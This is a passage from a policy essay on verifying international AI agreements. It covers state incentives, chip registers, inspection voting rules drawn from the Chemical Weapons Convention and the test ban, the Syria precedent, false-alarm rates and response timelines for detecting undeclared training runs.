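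Trump also opposed global regulation that might hold AI back at the Shenzhen summit, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. The White House science adviser had already told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In the same week, Trump proposed using AI to help verify the Biological Weapons Convention. His administration therefore seems to object less to verification than to giving an international body authority over American companies.

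China's government speaks much more warmly about international rules. In Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi asks China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat. Neither statement offers foreign inspectors access to a Chinese data centre, so it remains unclear what Beijing would let others check.

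Export controls make a Chinese declaration even harder. The United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect this to strain relations. If smuggled chips supply about a third of China's computing power, as Epoch AI estimates, a truthful register would show American investigators which chips had been smuggled and perhaps how. Beijing would have good reason to leave them out. A workable agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips a country already holds. Washington would dislike this because it would reward smuggling.

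### Companies and critics

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, with power to inspect systems and require audits. Anthropic's chief executive and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also want some form of international coordination. An international review would fit these positions, but under the accord that the leading companies signed at the White House, each company's reports stay inside that company.

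Nvidia has more to lose from monitoring of the hardware. In 2025 it publicly opposed building backdoors or "kill switches" into chips, arguing that attackers would exploit them and customers would lose trust. It later developed optional software that lets data-centre owners see where their chips are. A chipmaker that sells worldwide has a commercial reason to prefer a tool its customers control, but the security argument is serious, because a flaw in a compulsory reporting feature would affect every country at once.

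Some critics of international review, such as LaRoche and Panda, want strict oversight but would put domestic rules first. National rules don't need a rival's consent, and a legislature can correct them within a year or two, whereas a treaty may take a decade to amend. National rules also produce the records that any international body would later need. But each government will consider what its competitors might be doing when it sets its rules, and domestic rules give it no information about that. Governments should probably pass national reporting laws now and write them so that officials may share the results later.

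### Why a country in the lead might refuse

The United States holds more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China about 10 per cent. If every country reported in the same detail, American entries would fill most of the secretariat's files and describe work that others had not yet managed. Rivals would learn from the leader's declarations what is possible and roughly how much compute it takes. The leader would learn less in return, because its rivals would mostly be declaring things it has already done. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their own draft.

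The calculation is easier to see with numbers. Let *L* be the lead in months, *q* the chance in a given year that a rival secretly catches up, *r* the share of such surprises that a review would let the leader prevent, and *d* the months of lead that its own declarations give away in a year. On these terms alone, joining pays if

q × r × L > d

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If *L* is six, *r* is a half and *d* is two, then *q* must exceed 67 per cent, and few governments with a lead are that pessimistic. If a sealed checking machine cut the leak to half a month, the threshold would fall to 17 per cent. A longer lead is worth more to protect, but it also makes a successful surprise less likely, so a larger *L* can make the threshold easier or harder to meet.

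A country that is behind may refuse too. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the atomic bomb, proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. Under the plan, the United States would have given up its bombs only after inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first, because the American timetable would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the American monopoly continued. A Chinese official could object for much the same reason to a chip register that left the American lead intact.

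The formula also leaves out accidents. A model that escaped its developer's control could do as much damage in the leading country as in any other, no matter who trained it. Even a government sure of winning the race would therefore benefit from warning of a rival's dangerous training run, and it might accept a smaller lead to get that warning. How much of its lead it would give up depends on how likely its leaders think such an accident is, and Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

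## Who would decide that a state has broken the rules, and would the finding come in time?

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to accept three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, explain that Washington had originally wanted 20 on technical grounds, so that inspectors could visit a fifth of the unidentified seismic events in the Soviet Union. American negotiators later asked for eight to ten and then seven, and President Kennedy privately authorised them to settle for five.

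The original request implies about 100 unidentified events a year. If Soviet engineers had hidden five tests among them and inspectors had chosen events at random, three inspections would have had a 14 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, seven a 31 per cent chance, and 20 a 68 per cent chance. Seismologists could supply and improve such figures, and by 1962 they had found that fewer Soviet earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions than they had thought. But they could not tell whether a 31 per cent risk of exposure would deter Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader.

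Each government also had reasons unrelated to earthquakes. Conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad system. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He also believed he was accepting an American offer of two to four inspections, but according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the American negotiator insisted that he had said eight to ten. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections.

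### Anomaly, breach and response

An inspection is only one step in a case against a state. Suppose analysts detect the power rhythm of a training run in a State A data hall that is supposed to serve customers. This anomaly becomes a breach only when someone with the authority to decide finds that State A carried out an undeclared run above 10^26 operations. Governments then have to choose a response.

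Different groups usually inspect a state, judge whether it has broken the rules and decide on penalties. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how IAEA inspectors report to a board of 35 governments, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council, and how only the council can impose sanctions. The process can be slow. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in August 2002, the board found Iran in breach in September 2005, and the first UN sanctions followed in December 2006. A government can also respond without a finding of breach. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

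In an agreement between two rivals, each may also be able to block a finding against itself. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, a joint commission settled disputes by consensus. In January 2023 the US State Department told Congress that Russia was violating the treaty, and the next month Russia suspended its participation. If State A and its rival govern their secretariat jointly, each will probably have to judge the other for itself. The secretariat's evidence could still persuade allies and legislators who would not trust a rival's claim alone.

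### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 250 sites each report quarterly to an AI secretariat, and one of the 1,000 reports it receives in a year conceals a breach. The monitoring system catches 90 per cent of breaches and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest reports. It would therefore raise about ten false alarms a year and at most one genuine alarm. Only about 8 per cent of its alarms would be real, even though the system seems very accurate.

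A second check of the flagged reports changes this figure greatly if it is independent of the first. The table assumes that both checks have the same error rates.

| Procedure | Real breaches flagged per year | Honest reports flagged per year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 0.90 | 10 | 8% |
| Two independent checks | 0.81 | 0.1 | 89% |
| Two checks, but half the first check's false alarms also fool the second | 0.81 | 5 | 14% |
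| Two independent checks, with one breach every ten years | 0.08 | 0.1 | 45% |

The last row is a concern if the agreement works, because the better it deters cheating, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Officials who have seen many false alarms may dismiss a real one.

The same numbers can be applied to the 1963 dispute over inspection quotas. A secretariat with about 11 alarms to choose from and only three inspections a year would have a 25 per cent chance of detecting the breach and visiting the right site. Seven inspections would raise this to 57 per cent. A second independent check would raise it to 81 per cent under either quota, because there would be only about one alarm a year to follow up. State A and its rival might gain more by paying for the second check than by arguing over the number of inspections.

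### The inspection nobody has requested

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of breaking the rules can ask the Executive Council, a body of 41 member governments, to help clarify the matter. If doubts remain after 60 days, it can request a special session of all members. It can also skip these steps and request a challenge inspection.

The accuser sends the request to the council and to the head of the secretariat. *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, explains that the council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members agree, within 12 hours of receiving the request, that it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. That takes 31 of the 41 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote to let the inspection go ahead.

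The right to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention is about as strong a right of inspection as governments have ever granted, yet no member appears to have used it. Greengarden (2020) argued in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the United States should have requested one after a gas attack killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018. In 2025 the convention's secretariat was still reporting on its readiness to carry one out (OPCW, 2025).

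### Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013. By the following year other countries had removed the chemicals it declared, and all of them were later destroyed. The secretariat soon doubted that the declaration was complete. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the secretariat has raised 26 issues since 2014, and Syria had resolved only seven by May 2026. For years these issues remained anomalies, and the convention's members did not find Syria in breach.

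Investigators of actual gas attacks had a different problem, because they did not always have the authority to name the culprit. A joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW had that authority until November 2017, when its mandate ended after Russia vetoed a renewal. In June 2018 the convention's members voted 82 to 24 to let the secretariat's investigators assign responsibility. Russia objected that only the Security Council could do so. In April 2020 the secretariat's team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Al-Lataminah in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine.

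That report also settled the older question about the declaration. According to *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* by Abdulghany (2026), who heads a Syrian human rights group, the council reasoned in July 2020 that if Syria had used such weapons in 2017, it could not have declared and destroyed its whole programme earlier. For AI, the equivalent evidence would be a model with abilities that none of State A's declared training runs could explain.

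The council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open issues, and Syria did neither. In April 2021 the members suspended its right to vote and hold office in the organisation, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to the Oman Observer. Russia, China and Iran voted against. Newsday (2026) reports that no member had received this penalty before. It was still a mild penalty for using sarin, and it came four years after the attacks.

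Inspectors got proof of Syria's hidden stockpile only after the government that had hidden it fell in December 2024. The new government opened sites and handed over documents. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the secretariat now suspects more than 100 others. In May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. But when inspectors visited a military base near Aleppo in January 2026, 75 undeclared cylinders were missing. The two sides had postponed that visit in 2025 for security reasons.

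The discoveries did not end the political dispute. In June, Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself", according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta massacre* (2026). China's delegate welcomed Syria's cooperation but said that some of the organisation's accountability mechanisms had exceeded their mandates, according to Xinhua's *China calls for early resolution of Syrian chemical weapons issue* (2026). A government that rejects an investigator's authority can keep rejecting the findings even when the evidence is as tangible as a bomb, and evidence about a training run would be much easier to dismiss.

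In July 2026 the council restored Syria's rights by consensus, although 19 of the 26 issues were still open. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete every measure first, but in November 2025 the members had allowed the council to take account of progress instead. This was a reasonable way to reward a new, cooperative government. By September Syria had destroyed 42 bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). But restoring Syria's rights this way also means that ending a penalty, like imposing one, may depend on whether enough governments want to do it.

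### Votes to start an inspection

The test-ban treaty reverses the chemical convention's voting rule. An on-site inspection would need at least 30 votes in favour from a council of 51, so every abstention would help the accused state. The council would have four days to decide. The treaty is not in force, and no such vote has taken place.

The 2021 vote on Syria shows roughly how the two rules differ. If a test-ban council had split in the same proportions, about 33 members would have voted for an inspection, and it would have been blocked if four of them had abstained instead. Under the chemical rule, about five of the 41 council members would have voted to stop the inspection, far short of the 31 required. An AI agreement with many members should use the chemical rule, since many governments would rather abstain than offend a major AI power.

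Neither rule works between two rivals. New START gave each side up to 18 inspections a year, with no vote and no need to state a suspicion. A quota suits State A's agreement because a visit need not imply an accusation. The two sides could also spread the quota over several years, so that either could make more visits when it was worried. Kennedy and the British prime minister raised this idea with Khrushchev in an April 1963 letter, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963).

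### Should an anomaly start an inspection automatically?

The automatic trigger proposed by Andersson Sundén and colleagues, of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, would mean that no government had to make an accusation. Governments would have the political argument earlier, when they set the threshold, before any of them knew whose data centre would cross it first. This is an advantage, and the Syrian record suggests it could be a large one.

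But a single alarm should not trigger an inspection. In the example above, inspectors acting on one check would go out about 11 times a year, ten of them because of false alarms. If two independent checks both had to raise an alarm, inspectors would go out about once a year, usually for good reason. A first alarm could instead require the operator to produce its records within two days.

An operator that knows the threshold can also keep a hidden run just below it, so inspectors would still need to visit some sites at random. Somebody also has to keep the threshold up to date. The Uppsala proposal acknowledges that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, while the chemical convention's procedures of 1997 still largely work. Each revision would reopen the argument about where to set the threshold, and by then governments would know which countries the old one had caught. A technical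 committee with authority to adjust the threshold within fixed limits could avoid most of these disputes.

No procedure for triggering an inspection can force a state to admit inspectors. Russia stopped admitting New START inspectors in 2022 despite the treaty's inspection requirements. An AI agreement should therefore define refusal as a breach in itself, so that nobody has to prove what was happening inside the facility.

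### How old is the news in an annual review?

METR estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, which means it grows about threefold in six months and tenfold in a year. Suppose State A files a yearly declaration three months after the year ends, and the secretariat takes another three months to review it. When the review is finished, its newest facts will be six months old and its oldest 18 months old. Over 18 months, task lengths would have grown 32-fold. The reviewers might correctly report that no model came near a danger level during the declared year, even though several models had passed that level since.

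Task length is not a direct measure of danger, and the trend may slow. But even if task lengths doubled only every seven months, they would grow about sixfold in 18 months. The next table applies METR's rate to the procedures for chemical weapons.

| Step | Time | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection, from notice to access | Up to 5 days | 3% |
| Clarification before a special session | 60 days | 1.5 times |
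| Syria's deadline in 2020 | 90 days | 1.8 times |
| From the Al-Lataminah report to Syria's suspension | 12 months | 10 times |

The inspection itself is fairly quick, and most of the delay comes from the governments' deliberations. The IAEA sets its detection goals by how long a state would need to make weapon parts. An AI agreement should also count the time that governments take to decide and act:

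t_detect + t_find + t_respond < t_run

where t_run is the time a cheat needs to finish the forbidden run. At the usual assumed speed, 30,000 hidden H100s would need 97 days. If analysts noticed them after 30 days, spent 60 days on clarification and waited five for access, inspectors would enter on day 95. The governments would have two days left to agree on a finding and respond. After that the model would exist, and a state could copy it to a disk and deny everything.

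### Advance notice, continuous monitoring and agreed responses

Reviewers could establish a breach more quickly if State A had to declare large runs before starting them, because they would not need to argue about the purpose of an undeclared one. But the 30,000 chips would not cross the threshold of 10^26 operations until the last day, so State A could claim until then that it had intended to stop before reaching it. The agreement could close this gap by requiring an explanation for any undeclared run that passes 10^25 operations, which the hidden cluster would do on the tenth day.

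With continuous monitoring, analysts could notice a run within days, but they would have many more chances to be wrong. Daily checks at 250 sites would produce about 91,000 results a year. If 1 per cent of them were false alarms, the secretariat would have more than 900 to investigate. Keeping the number to ten would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 9,000. In simulations, the building-level power meters described earlier produced one false alarm in 1,000 site-days. That rate would mean about 91 false alarms a year, so the meters would be useful as a first check but not as the only one.

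Governments can save the most time by agreeing on responses beforehand. The first steps should be easy for an honest state to bear. For example, if a second check confirmed an unexplained alarm, State A could be required to pause the suspicious work until inspectors arrived. Pausing all 75,000 chips at an average site for five days would cost about $18 million at $2 per chip-hour, which is a small sum for a frontier developer. If State A refused, its rival could suspend its own reporting or stop supplying chips without waiting for a vote. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) discusses the incident line that US officials announced in September. Governments could use that line to raise the first question within hours, though not to settle it.

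The later steps are harder to write down. A government may promise to punish a breach and then find that it needs the offender's help with a war or a trade deal. Agreeing on responses in advance makes backing down more embarrassing but cannot prevent it.

### How much certainty is enough?

Panda and McKeon warn against designing verification around the worst case. They accept that governments cannot ignore catastrophic possibilities, and note that American planners never fully stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. But a large enough lead in AI might be lasting and decisive, a possibility Daley also raises. If so, missing one training run might matter more than being right about many others.

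In 1988 the negotiator Paul Nitze described the American standard for effective verification, which was that it could reveal a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to deny the violator any benefit. The standard allowed small violations to go undetected. This worked for missiles, since a few extra ones made little difference to arsenals of thousands. It is harder to apply to State A, where 1 per cent of the chips could complete a forbidden run in about three months.

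In the false-alarm example, each side's position depends on how much more harm it thinks a missed breach does than a false alarm. If the secretariat opens a case whenever either of its two checks raises an alarm, it will miss only 1 per cent of breaches but investigate about 20 honest reports a year. If it waits for both checks to agree, it will miss 19 per cent of breaches but investigate an honest report only about once in ten years. With one breach a year, the first policy is better if a missed breach does more than about 110 times as much harm as a false alarm. Anyone who thinks a single hidden run could decide the contest will readily accept that a missed breach is that harmful.

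But false alarms can also destroy an agreement. If each unfounded inspection carried a 1 per cent chance that the inspected country would leave, 20 a year would create a 63 per cent chance that a country would leave within five years. If one of the two rivals left, nobody would be monitoring for later breaches. False alarms can therefore lead to the same disaster as a missed training run, and a designer needs to account for both.

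The solution is to require more certainty for more serious action. One alarm from either check should be enough for a request for records, which is not an accusation. An inspection or a pause should require two alarms, and a serious penalty should wait for what the inspectors find. In theory, the secretariat would then follow up 99 per cent of breaches in some way, while honest states would mostly face only requests for records. The real figure would be lower, because a clever cheat would look for a method that defeats both checks.

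This would not satisfy a government that will not accept even a 1 per cent chance of missing a breach. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, answered similar critics by arguing that the United States would run a greater risk without a test ban than with one. He did not get a complete ban, and Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number of inspections would have secured one. The United States and the Soviet Union went on testing nuclear weapons underground for more than a quarter of a century.
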